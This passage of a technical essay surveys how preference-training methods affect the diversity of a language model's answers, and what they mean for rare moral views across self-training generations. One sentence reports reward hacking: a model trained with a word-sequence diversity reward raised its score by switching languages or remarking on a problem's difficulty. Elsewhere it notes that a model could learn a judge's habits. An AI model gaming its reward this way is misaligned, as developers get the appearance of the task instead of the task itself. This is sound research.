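Dropping the base model entirely produces nonsense, and keeping it in the usual way amplifies majorities. Slocum and colleagues separated its two effects. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy a weight α and the base model's influence its own weight, here called κ. It maximizes

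Σ π(y) r(y) + αH(π) + κ Σ π(y) ln π_base(y)

and the best solution is

π(y) proportional to π_base(y)^(κ/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Ordinary RLHF is the case where α and κ are equal. With α = 1 and κ = 0, the solution is Xiao and colleagues' preference matching. With α = 1 and a small κ, answers are nearly proportional to the raters' preferences but lean slightly towards those more likely under the base model. Suppose again that the base model splits 90/10 and the raters 60/40. With κ = 0.1, ordinary RLHF (α = 0.1) gives the majority answer 99.8% of the time, α = 0.2 gives it 96% of the time, and α = 1 gives it 65% of the time.

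The ratio α/κ works like a sampling temperature for whole texts. Ordinary temperature changes the odds of each token separately, so unlikely tokens can accumulate until a sentence becomes incoherent. In one example, Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, and the DPO model named the doctor Amelia in both sample stories. Raising the ordinary temperature to 1.4 varied the stories but also produced strings of non-words and code. Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 varied the names, relatives and plots and kept the English readable.

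The main comparison used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on a human preference dataset, with κ = 0.1 and ratios from 1 to 11. It compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts using embedding distance and a judge model's ratings of content variety and logical disagreement. The method beat DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure, and it beat every alternative sampling method on six. On hard school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts allowed, it did 10% better than DPO, probably because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. DPO did better on easy and medium problems.

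In practice, quality dropped as α approached 1, which is full proportionality, and the best results came from settings between that and ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise is one reason, because raters disagree with each other about 37% of the time on this dataset and much of that is probably error. Amplifying the majority then cancels some of the error, as taking a vote would. More of the disagreement on moral questions is likely to be genuine, so an α chosen for general quality may be too low for them.

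In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues measure the diversity of political representation in the outputs. Their logical disagreement score has the same limitation as the contradiction scores described earlier.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues kept the KL penalty and changed the rewards. Their method takes the answers above a quality threshold and picks the one with the highest probability under the base model as an anchor. It gives every other answer above the threshold the anchor's reward plus a bonus of (1/β) × ln(p_anchor/p), where p and p_anchor are the base model's probabilities for that answer and the anchor. The bonus cancels the base model's preferences among these answers, so the optimal policy gives them all the same probability.

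In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with this change produced both about equally often. Another experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on chat prompts and tested it on creative ones. Compared with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, the better version raised word variety from 0.50 to 0.57 on the EAD scale and the number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.0 to 4.6. Embedding distance stayed at 0.19, below the base model's 0.22. The third experiment was on drug design. None of the three tasks required a model to give a moral or political view, and treating all good answers as equal would in any case lose the proportions in which raters preferred them.

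### Other divergences

The usual RLHF penalty, the reverse KL (KL(π‖π_base)), barely increases when a model loses a rare view, as the starvation example showed. Researchers have therefore also tried the forward KL (KL(π_base‖π)).

GX-Chen and colleagues derived the best solution with a forward KL penalty:

π(y) = π_base(y) / (β × (Λ − r(y)))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a rare view with a reward gap of Δ, this formula implies a retention factor of about 1/(1 + βΔ) in place of exp(−βΔ). When βΔ is 5, the view keeps 17% of its share instead of 0.7%. When βΔ is 100, it keeps about 1% instead of practically nothing. The decline is much gentler, but 17% per generation would still reduce a 1% view to one answer in 3,600 after two rounds.

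If the rewards are equal, a forward KL penalty keeps the base model's proportions, as a reverse KL penalty does. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that a forward penalty has the same optimum as a reverse penalty with transformed rewards. The transformation never changes which answer ranks higher. Xiao and colleagues show that no f-divergence penalty, including both kinds of KL, removes the base model's bias.

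Results on reasoning tasks are mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the reverse KL helps explain why models often get better at solving a problem in one try but worse at solving it within many attempts, and they recommend other divergences. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse KL did better than the forward KL on mathematics, probably because the forward KL kept more entropy than was useful. That extra entropy could be useful for moral questions, but mathematics benchmarks cannot show whether it would reflect different moral positions.

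f-DPO is a version of DPO that lets developers choose the divergence. Slocum and colleagues used it as a baseline, with settings from the reverse KL to the forward KL, and found that models trained with it gave incoherent answers beyond the forward KL.

### Keeping entropy in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning already minimizes a forward KL, from the training data to the model. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower limit on the cost of dropping part of the data. If a view has a share a of the training answers and a share b of the model's answers, the divergence is at least

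a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This penalty grows without limit as b approaches zero, so the penalty for losing a view completely is very large. But the penalty for losing most of a view can be small. For example, it is only 0.014 for cutting a view from 1% to 0.1%, as in the starvation example.

The guarantee also covers only what is in the data. Fine-tuning sets often contain one answer per prompt, and the best fit to a single answer gives it a probability of 1. Entropy-preserving fine-tuning adds an entropy bonus to the loss so that the model keeps some probability for other answers. Suppose a question has two possible positions and the data contains only the common one. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the best solution gives the other position 0.005% of the answers, which rises to about 10% at a weight of 0.5 and 22% at a weight of 1. These shares depend only on the weight, so they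 would be the same whether half the population held the missing position or nobody did.

Bhatia and colleagues tracked political stances through supervised fine-tuning with the ordinary loss. Their method could also be used to test whether adding an entropy bonus preserves a range of stances or only varied wording.

### GFlowNets

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. If two possible answers had rewards of 3 and 2, a GFlowNet would choose them 60% and 40% of the time, while ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty would always choose the first.

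This is fairly simple for text, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each finished text. The training loss can be the square of

ln Z + ln π(y) − ln R(y)

where R(y) is the reward, which must be positive, and Z is a number that the model learns along the way. When the loss is zero for every text, π(y) = R(y)/Z.

What a GFlowNet preserves depends on R. If R(y) is exp(r(y)), with r from a Bradley–Terry reward model, the result is the same as preference matching. If R(y) is π_base(y) × exp(βr(y)), the result is the exponential tilt, including its collapse at high β. A GFlowNet trains a model to match a target distribution, so a narrow target will still produce a narrow model.

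Hu and others fine-tuned language models with GFlowNets in 2023. *GDPO* (2024) applied the idea to preference data, as an alternative to RLHF and DPO. It reports more varied answers than existing methods while keeping the model in line with human preferences. Its answers were also shorter than those from DPO-like methods, averaging about 69 tokens. The paper links this variety to representing a broader range of users, but it measures diversity with embeddings.

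### A hundred phrasings against two

All of these methods share a limitation, which a small example with made-up numbers can show.

Suppose people can answer the question about eating animals in 102 ways, of which 100 are phrasings of the common view and two are phrasings of the starvation position. The base model gives the starvation position 1% of the time, split evenly between its two phrasings, and the common view 99% of the time, split evenly among its 100.

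If every text earns the same reward, a pure entropy bonus makes all 102 texts equally likely, so the rare view gets 2/102, or about 2%. Sampling in proportion to reward gives the same result. Both methods spread probability over texts without accounting for the number of positions.

The difference matters more if the rare position is popular among raters. Suppose 40% of raters hold it and every rater picks the answer that matches their own position, so any phrasing of the common position beats any phrasing of the rare one 60% of the time. The table gives the share of answers that would express the rare position in each case if training reached its optimum.

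| Training goal | All texts equally rewarded | 40% of raters prefer the rare position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, β = 10 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Forward KL penalty, β = 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Entropy bonus, weight 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| Preference matching | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| GFlowNet with reward exp(r) | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Separate weights, α = 1 and κ = 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Equal probability for all good answers | 2.0% | 2.0% |

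Preference matching works as intended, since any common phrasing is 1.5 times as likely as any rare one. But there are 50 times as many common phrasings, so the position that 40% of raters prefer gets 1.3% of the answers. The fault is in how the reward model extends its results from pairs to larger sets. It treats every text as a separate candidate, so each new phrasing of a position increases that position's total share. Real raters who choose by position would not change their minds because someone had reworded the other side's answer.

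In real text, the number of possible phrasings also grows steeply with length. An entropy bonus may therefore favour positions that take many words to explain, such as those with several qualifications, over blunt ones. This could be part of the reason Llama's answers became so much longer under preference matching.

The entropy-based methods have one advantage for self-training, which is that a rare position's share need not shrink with each generation. With ordinary RLHF at β = 10, the rare position in the second column keeps about 1.7% of its share, and if the next base model learns from those answers, its share falls by the same factor again. Preference matching gives it a 1.3% share in every generation, because the base model's leaning plays no part in the solution. The reward model then anchors the proportions, but only as long as it reflects what people currently prefer. A reward model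 trained on another model's judgments could narrow along with the language models.

A method has to count positions to protect them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by how often the model currently produces that outcome. Rare outcomes then get a higher reward, and training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward. If each text is an outcome, the starvation position gets 2% again. If a judge sorts the texts into positions and each position is an outcome, equal rewards give it 50%, far above the share of people who hold it in the original example. To get any particular share, developers would have to set a target distribution over views.

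Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, also work with distinct alternatives. They collect several different actions that lead to success from a given point in a task, then train the model towards the base model's proportions raised to a power between 0 and 1, normally 0.5. If each alternative were a moral position, a 99/1 split would become about 91/9, so the common view would stay in the lead but the rare one would appear often enough to be seen. Among the methods they compared, theirs best combined success and variety on two sets of game-like tasks and one of online shopping tasks, where it is easy to check whether an action worked. For moral positions, people would have to decide which alternatives count as acceptable.

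## Choosing diverse pairs and rewarding varied answers

Preference training learns from the answers developers give it, so developers can also protect variety by changing which answers they reward, leaving the rest of the procedure much the same. Every such method needs a rule for when two answers count as different, and that rule largely determines whether a rare moral position benefits.

### Pairing an unusual good answer with a common bad one

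For DPO, developers often let the model write a pool of answers and pair the one that a reward model scores highest with the one it scores lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only the choice of pair. Their method, DivPO, has five steps for each prompt:

1. The model writes a pool of answers (100 in one of the tasks).
2. A reward model scores each answer.
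3. A threshold, ρ, splits the pool. It is a percentage of the distance between the lowest and the highest score. Answers within ρ of the top form the chosen group, and answers within ρ of the bottom form the rejected group.
4. A diversity criterion picks the most unusual answer from the chosen group and the least unusual one from the rejected group.
5. The model trains on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

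At ρ = 0 the method is the same as DPO, and at ρ = 50% every answer falls into one of the groups. The team tried three criteria for how unusual an answer is. The first is how improbable its text is under the model, and the second is how rare its words are within the group. For the third, a larger model picks the most unique answer, with instructions to consider rare words and phrase structure.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two creative tasks. In one, the model invented a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Over 10,000 outputs, the number of different values averaged 24% of the valid outputs before training, 20% after DPO and 45% after DivPO, with almost no change in the reward score. In the other task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. The table shows the results with the probability criterion. The win rate is the share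 of comparisons in which the reward model scored the trained model's output above the untrained model's.

| Training | Different words in 16 answers (of 80) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | – |
| DPO | 31 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 65 | 54% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72 | 40% |

Variety reduces performance slightly at first and much more later. Neither task involves positions that a model could lose, so the results are not direct evidence about moral views.

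### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced Darling, a reinforcement learning method that includes diversity in the reward. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier trained on human judgments labels each pair as the same or different in meaning. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if there were four jokes about programming and two relied on the same pun on "bug", those two would each score 2/3 and the other two would score 1. Darling multiplies this score by the quality reward, so an answer has to be both good and different from the others to get a high reward.

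On a benchmark that counts distinct answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score fell from 5.3 to 2.1 after training for quality alone. It scored 5.5 after training with Darling and 4.3 after DivPO. Darling also had the highest win rate on a standard test of answer quality, at 55%, compared with 49% for training on quality alone and 44% for DivPO.

Li and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. Quality did not drop, but the number of distinct answers fell to 3.6. On mathematics problems, the model learned to increase this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

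The diversity reward depends on which answers the classifier treats as different. When asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the trained 70-billion-parameter model named the brand Bellroy in two of four answers, with different reasons. Li and colleagues describe those answers as meaningfully distinct. A classifier that treated moral answers the same way would reward two justifications for "never wrong" as readily as two opposing positions.

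### Different routes and different trade-offs

Direct Diversity Optimization counts answers as different only if they lead to different actions, however they are worded. Ko and colleagues take a successful attempt at a task, return to a point in the middle of it, and ask a much larger model for other actions. The larger model then continues the task from each alternative to the end, which shows whether it succeeds. Training moves the odds between successful actions towards the target described in the previous section, and always ranks successful actions above failed ones.

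Averaged over three sets of tasks, the trained model succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 68% for DPO. It found 0.40 different successful routes per attempt. The starting model, before preference training, found 0.36, DPO 0.31, and two adapted versions of DivPO 0.32 and 0.33, so only the new method widened the range. Giving all successful actions equal target odds worked less well than a compromise between equal odds and the starting model's proportions.

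Rewards often have several parts, such as one score for each test that a program must pass. In *Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO; Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the model writes three answers in a row and can see its earlier ones. The method scores the answers under many random weightings of the reward's parts, and the reward for the whole set is the average of the best score under each weighting. A set therefore earns more if its answers are good at different things. Two answers with identical scores on every part count as the same answer, even if their text differs.

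On questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, the best of 30 answers scored 0.83 after VPO and 0.73 after standard reinforcement learning. VPO kept this advantage over standard training on the other three tasks, though on one of them a method that directly trains for the best of several answers did about as well as VPO. Standard training did better when the model had only one attempt per programming problem. VPO did not help on a general preference dataset where the five parts of the reward nearly always gave the same answer the higher score.

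### What each rule does to the starvation position

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to the question about eating animals, and one answer takes the starvation position and scores high enough on quality to remain a candidate. The outcomes below follow from the rules, and nobody has tested them on moral views.

| What counts as different | Effect on the starvation position |
|---|---|
| Improbable text (DivPO) | Often passed over, because long or odd versions of the common view are less probable still |
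| Rare words (DivPO) | Chosen only if it happens to use unusual words |
| A judge model's choice (DivPO) | Chosen if the judge has instructions to compare positions |
| Meaning, by classifier (Darling) | Gets a large bonus if the classifier groups answers by position |
| A different action (Direct Diversity Optimization) | Kept if someone defines positions as actions and accepts this one |
| A different reward profile (VPO) | Kept if some part of the reward reflects the people who hold it |

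The probability criterion fails because a few extra tokens can lower a text's probability more than a rare position does, so a rambling defence of eating meat would look more diverse than a concise statement of the starvation position. Xiao and colleagues suspected this effect of length in their answer pairs. Direct Diversity Optimization also takes its target odds from the probabilities of whole outputs, so differences in answer length would distort those odds too.

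Darling can reward a rare view too much. In a group of eight answers, seven common and one rare, each common answer has a diversity of 1/7 and the rare one has a diversity of 1. If all eight are equally good, the rare answer earns seven times the reward of each common one. Its advantage shrinks as it becomes more common and disappears when the two positions have equal shares. If nothing else counteracted this, a view that 1% of people hold would end up in half of the answers. But a view earns the bonus only when it appears, and if it made up 1% of answers, 92% of groups of eight would not contain it.

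VPO's result depends on where the reward's parts come from. Suppose one part is a rating by people who accept eating animals and the other is a rating by people who hold the starvation position. An answer for each side scores 0.9 with its own group and 0.1 with the other. Either answer alone earns 0.5 on average over all weightings, while a set with both earns 0.7, so training favors keeping both. If the parts were helpfulness and clarity, the two answers might get the same scores, and including the second would add nothing. The random weightings also don't reflect the size of each group.

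### When the quality score comes first

All of this assumed that the rare answer had passed the quality test. In DivPO, an answer outside the chosen group can never become the preferred one, however unusual it is. If scores are scaled so that the worst answer in the pool has 0 and the best has 1, a starvation answer that scores 0.6 falls between the two groups at ρ = 30% and is not used in training. It would need ρ = 40% to enter the chosen group, and at that setting the win rate in the five-word task was 54%, compared with 84% for DPO.

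The threshold also depends on the worst answer in the pool, so a single nonsensical answer could determine whether a moral position passes. If the worst answer scored 0, the cut-off at ρ = 30% would be 0.7, and a starvation answer scoring 0.8 would pass. Raising the worst score to 0.5 would raise the cut-off to 0.85 and exclude it.

DivPO is still less likely than DPO to penalize an unpopular view directly. DPO rejects the lowest-scoring answer, which might well be the starvation answer. DivPO rejects the most common of the low-scoring answers, so it would seldom reject the rare view.

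Quality scores on moral questions may favour a single position. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with scoring criteria written by experts. An algorithm that matches answer probabilities to rewards did not do better than algorithms that maximize the reward, although they had expected it to. On real-world dilemmas, one model's average score rose from 0.37 to 0.67 with the best maximizing method and to 0.60 with the matching one.

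Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment does not necessarily require algorithms that preserve diversity. But the scores don't measure the range of views, because a model that always gave the same well-rated answer would score perfectly. Their other results are more informative. When they mapped 500 high-scoring answers to each question by meaning, the answers to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while those to moral dilemmas mostly formed one. They also compared six answers, two from each of three training methods, to a dilemma about a fashion blogger whom a brand had offered career opportunities for praising a poor dress. All six recommended writing an honest but constructive review and talking privately with the brand.

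The experts' criteria allow for several defensible conclusions, so the clustering doesn't necessarily mean that only one conclusion is good. It could come from the small judge model that supplied the rewards, from the models' own tendencies, or from an encoder that places texts on the same topic close together. Whatever the cause, if only answers with one recommendation score well, applying a diversity criterion to the high scorers can only select different versions of that recommendation.

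Filters for odd answers create a similar problem. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) chooses varied solutions to mathematics problems by their embeddings and word sequences, but first removes answers whose embeddings lie far from the rest. This keeps out gibberish, but a rare moral view could be lost at either step. The filter may discard it as an outlier if the encoder represents it as different, and the later selection is unlikely to favor it if the encoder does not.

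Defining quality as *Overton* coverage avoids some of this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) mainly rewards a model for covering viewpoints that people hold, with a smaller reward for making each viewpoint distinct. The model still earns nothing for a view that isn't on the list of human viewpoints. Without the smaller reward, a 3-billion-parameter model padded its answers to raise its coverage. Giving the smaller reward too much weight improved distinctness by only 1–2% and noticeably reduced coverage.

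### Whether the variety lasts

The experiments with DivPO, Darling, Direct Diversity Optimization and VPO each cover one training run, with no successor model trained on the results. The online version of DivPO comes closest to a loop, because the model writes new answers at every step and learns from them immediately. In the task of inventing people, online training made DPO's narrowing worse, with a share of different values of 8.5%, compared with 20% when all the pairs came from the original model. With DivPO and the word-frequency criterion, online training raised the share from 45% to 54%. Training on the model's own latest answers therefore amplified the selection rule's existing tendency. The team used a single prompt and compared final results, so the experiment does not show how variety changes from one model generation to the next.

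Qin and colleagues measured how variety changed over six rounds of training. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems, and the team paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and trained the model further on the pairs with DPO. In the plain version, variety declined from round to round, and it declined more when the model wrote 50 solutions per problem than when it wrote ten. When the team selected for diversity from the solutions of all rounds so far, variety held steady or grew, and accuracy was about the same.

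Keeping the old solutions was not enough by itself. With ten solutions per problem on the harder of two problem sets, it left variety slightly lower than in the plain loop, and selecting for diversity made a more consistent difference. But selection worked better with old data. A pool that kept earlier solutions stayed more varied than one of the same size that the latest model wrote afresh each round, even though the first took 60 solutions per problem over the six rounds and the second took 210. Qin and colleagues infer that later sampling cannot easily recover variety lost in early rounds. For a rare moral view, this suggests selecting for diversity from the first generation and keeping the selected answers.

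Correct answers to a mathematics problem all give the same result, so these experiments tracked different ways of reaching it. Most of their measures used words or embeddings, though one counted distinct sequences of equations. Learning whether moral views persist in the same way would require repeating the experiment on moral questions, with each answer labelled by the position it takes.

How long a gain lasts also depends on how developers train later generations. Suppose diverse selection raises the starvation position from 1% to 5% of a model's answers, and developers then return to ordinary training with a retention factor of 0.5, replacing the old data each time. The position would fall below 1% again within three generations. If developers kept selecting for variety, its share could hold, as long as each generation's pool still contained the position.

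## Setting a target distribution over views

Developers can list the positions on a moral question, state how often each should appear, and train the model towards those shares. A diversity bonus instead rewards uncommon views, whatever share the developers want them to have.

### Adding a target to RLHF

Dierking and colleagues keep the usual RLHF objective and add a third term. Let p(s) be the share of a model's answers that express position s, and q(s) the share the developer wants. Training then maximizes

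Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) × KL(π‖π_base) − (1/η) × KL(p‖q)

The new term penalizes a gap between the model's shares and the target, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger.

The first two terms equal a constant minus (1/β) × KL(π‖π*), where π* is the optimum of ordinary RLHF, the exponential tilt. That divergence has one part for positions and one for the answers within each position:

KL(π‖π*) = KL(p‖p*) + Σ p(s) × KL(π within s‖π* within s)

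Here p* gives the positions' shares under ordinary RLHF. The target concerns only positions, so the best policy keeps RLHF's mix of answers within each position, which makes the second part zero. It remains to minimize

(1/β) × KL(p‖p*) + (1/η) × KL(p‖q)

Written out, this is (1/β + 1/η) times

Σ p(s) × [ln p(s) − (1 − α) ln p*(s) − α ln q(s)], with α = β/(β + η)

Apart from a constant, the sum is itself a KL divergence, and it is smallest when

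p(s) is proportional to p*(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α

The solution is a weighted geometric mean of what RLHF would produce and what the developer asked for.

Suppose a base model splits evenly between two positions, the reward for the majority position is higher by 1, β is 5 and η is 1. Ordinary RLHF makes the majority position e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the minority position, which leaves the minority 0.7%. With a 70/30 target and α = 5/6, the odds become 148^(1/6) × (7/3)^(5/6) ≈ 4.7, and the minority gets about 18%. As β grows without limit, the odds approach (7/3) × e^η ≈ 6.3, so the minority's share approaches 14% instead of zero. The table shows how much the minority's share depends on η.

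| Strength of the target | Minority share, β = 5 | β = 50 | β without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 0.7% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| η = 5 | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| η = 1 | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| η = 0.1 | 28% | 28% | 28% |

A weak penalty thus keeps a view from disappearing but can leave it with a very small share. The reward gap matters just as much, because it affects the limit only through its product with η.

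The formula can also be used to predict the effect of self-training, which Dierking and colleagues do not discuss. If each new base model inherits the shares of its predecessor's answers, and the developers apply the same reward and target every time, then with β = 5 and η = 1 the minority's share is 17.7% after one generation, 14.2% after two and 13.7% after three, and it settles at 13.6%. Under ordinary RLHF, it would be about 0.005% after two generations. Like human data in an anchored training set, the target pulls every generation back towards the same shares. For the starvation position, with a target of 1%, a reward gap of 0.1, β = 50 and η = 1, the share would stay at about 0.91%, while ordinary RLHF would cut it to 0.007% in one round.

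This objective also avoids the problem of counting phrasings. In the example with 100 phrasings of the common view and two of the rare one, preference matching gave 1.3% of the answers to a position that 40% of raters preferred. With a target of 40%, β = 10 and η = 1, this objective would give that position 24%. Dierking and colleagues prove that replacing an answer with several rewordings changes nothing, provided the rewordings have the same reward and the same total probability.

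Within each position, however, the ordinary RLHF optimum still applies, so a large β concentrates the answers on whichever version earns the most reward. If the list has a single entry for "eating animals is wrong", that entry could stay at its 20% target while the starvation position, which falls under it, disappeared.

Earlier methods could also match a target, but Dierking and colleagues point out that those methods lacked this combination. Group Distributional Preference Optimization, by Yao and others, trains a model to express beliefs in stated proportions, but it needs training answers already labelled by belief. Other methods adjust a model so that, for example, a given fraction of its texts contain a male name, but they cannot include a separate reward.

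### From the formula to a training run

Estimating p for each prompt would take many samples per prompt, so the practical version, stance-distribution matching, pools answers across prompts. A judge model decides whether each question touches the chosen value dimension. If it does, the model being trained writes eight answers, and a judge places each one on a scale from 1 to 7. Training keeps a running count of roughly the last 256 placements. Each answer earns a bonus of (1/η) × (ln q − ln p̂) on top of its ordinary reward, where p̂ is the share of recent placements at the same point on the scale. The bonus is positive for underused stances and negative for overused ones. Off-topic or incoherent answers get a fixed penalty larger than any other penalty.

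Pooling weakens the guarantee, because a model can meet the target by answering each question from one side only, provided different questions favour different sides in the right proportions. Dierking and colleagues consider this arguably more natural, since a per-prompt target requires a model to change its stance when someone repeats a question. The theorems above do not cover the pooled version.

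The test was small, with two runs of one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on 467 open-ended questions from the CDEval benchmark. In each run, a reward model pushed the model's answers toward one side of one value dimension, while a target held them to a stated mix on another.

- In one run, the reward favoured competition and status. The target for attitudes to hierarchy put half the answers on each side, many of them at the extremes. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24.
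- In the other, the reward favoured indulgence, and the target covered individualism and collectivism. The divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because neutral answers, which the target left out, fell from 24% to 14%.

The rewarded dimension still moved to one side, reaching a probability of 97% in the first run and 91% in the second, so the target did not stop the reward from working. The second run improved less, partly because many questions about individualism also concern indulgence and the two goals conflicted.

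GPT-5.6-Luna both supplied the training signal and measured the result, so a model could score better by learning the judge's habits. Dierking and colleagues say the natural next step is to try better-validated judges. They compared each final model with its starting model, but not with a run that had the same reward and no target. Both targets were symmetrical, so the experiment did not test a target with a small minority.

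A view with a 1% share would be harder to maintain. As with Darling, the bonus applies only when an answer expresses the view, and there is a 53% chance that none of the 64 answers in a training update would do so.

### Letting several rewards choose the data

Developers can also influence the shares without a target, by changing the rewards used to select the training data. In theory, a loop that selects data with one reward narrows towards the outputs that reward scores highest. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* (Falahati and colleagues, ICML 2026) analyses a loop with two rewards and no added human data. In each round, the model writes a pool of candidates, and one is selected using the first reward with probability w, or the second reward otherwise. Higher-scoring candidates are more likely to be selected. The next model trains only on the selected candidates.

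When the pool is large, the probability of each output x changes as follows:

p_next(x) = p(x) × [w × e^r₁(x)/Z₁ + (1 − w) × e^r₂(x)/Z₂]

Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂. Falahati and colleagues prove that the loop settles on a mixture of both rewards' favourites under these conditions:

- The outputs that each reward rates near its best form two groups that do not overlap.
- The starting model gives both groups some probability.
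- Every output outside the groups loses probability in each round.
- Each reward scores the other side's favourites much lower than its own.

The last condition limits "leakage." If the first reward also gives fairly good scores to the second group, selection with that reward sometimes picks from the second group, and the shares move away from w and 1 − w. The first group's share is exactly w when there is no leakage. Otherwise, the proof guarantees only that the share falls in a range around w, which can extend down to zero if leakage is too high.

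The range hides how badly leakage can treat a small group, which a simplified case makes visible. The following calculation applies their update rule to two positions and is not a result from the paper. Suppose each reward gives its own position a score higher by Δ than the other position, and let κ = e^(−Δ). Setting the update factor for both positions to 1 shows that a position whose supporters make a share v of the selections settles at

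(v − (1 − v) × κ)/(1 − κ)

If this is zero or negative, the position disappears.

| Share of selections, v | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.7% | 24% | 28% | 30% |
| 10% | Disappears | Disappears | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 1% | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | 0.3% |

A position survives only if Δ is larger than ln((1 − v)/v), so the rarer a view is, the less often its selectors can choose the other side's answer. For a 1% view the threshold is about 4.6, so each selector, given one answer from each side, must choose their own side more than 99% of the time. Few raters would be that consistent, because they also care about clarity, tone and length.

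The paper's image experiments gave similar results. The team retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 photographs with two rewards, each favoring one class. When each reward was used for half the selections, the entropy over the ten classes was 1.10. It fell to 0.79 at a 60/40 split and to 0.04 at 70/30, barely above the 0.03 for a single reward. An entropy of 0.04 across two classes corresponds to a split of roughly 99 to 1. With five rewards used equally, entropy reached 1.69. Using several rewards equally therefore preserved variety, but a preference used for 30% of selections almost disappeared.

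Falahati and colleagues interpret the final mixture as a bargain between the two preferences. In the Nash bargaining solution, each side compares its outcome with what it would get if the talks failed, and the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains. Here, failed talks would leave a side with its worst case, a model that produces only the other side's favourites. If the first side's position has share a, its gain is proportional to a and the other side's to 1 − a. Weighting the gains by influence gives the product a^w × (1 − a)^(1−w), which is largest at a = w. The bargain is fair only relative to w, which is chosen by whoever runs the loop, and the result is exact only when there is no leakage.

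In the main paper's language experiment, the team retrained GPT-2 with two rewards, each with a different target text length. The entropy of the lengths the model produced stayed higher when the two targets were further apart. This shows that conflicting rewards can keep one measurable property of text from settling on a single value. The experiment did not involve opinions, though, and a model could write texts of every length and take the same side in all of them.

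### Matching the shares people actually hold

Other teams start from data about people and try to reproduce its proportions.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), Kim and colleagues argue that a model's outputs should be proportional to the number of evaluators who hold each preference. In their example, slightly more than half of the evaluators prefer one answer and the rest prefer another. RLHF without a restraining penalty gives the majority's answer every time. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that evaluators would prefer to any alternative. If support for the first answer falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, both methods switch entirely to the other answer, whereas a proportional policy would change by 0.2 percentage points.

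When there are two answers, pairwise comparisons show exactly what share of raters favours each, but with three answers they may not. If half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. Ordinary preference data consists of such pairs, so developers cannot always use it to determine what share a view should have, and they need surveys or rankings from identified people.

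*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions and 70,000 pairs of a subpopulation and its distribution of responses. Training models to predict those distributions reduced the gap between model and human answers by up to 46% compared with baseline methods, and the gains carried over to new surveys and groups. The aim was to help researchers predict survey results, so the model learns what a named group would answer, which is closer to steerability than to a default distribution. A smaller average gap also does not show that a model still gives rare answers. The invented model B, for example, came close to the survey without ever answering "always".

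In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), which combines steering and matching, Sorensen, Newman and others argue that current post-training can make a model worse at following information in its prompt about whose answers to give, covering the possible outputs and matching a target distribution. They built Spectrum Suite, a collection of datasets, to measure all three abilities and to train on. They report that their method improves these abilities compared with pretrained models and, to their knowledge, is the first to match target distributions better than the pretrained model does. If that holds for moral questions, it would matter for self-training, because returning to the base model in each generation can only restore the range that the base model already had.

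Dynamic Moral Profiling changes the prompt without changing the model's weights. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 human judgments and the reasons for them. They grouped the values mentioned in those reasons into 60 categories. Ten values accounted for 82% of the mentions in models' reasons, while people's ten most common values accounted for 35% of the mentions in theirs.

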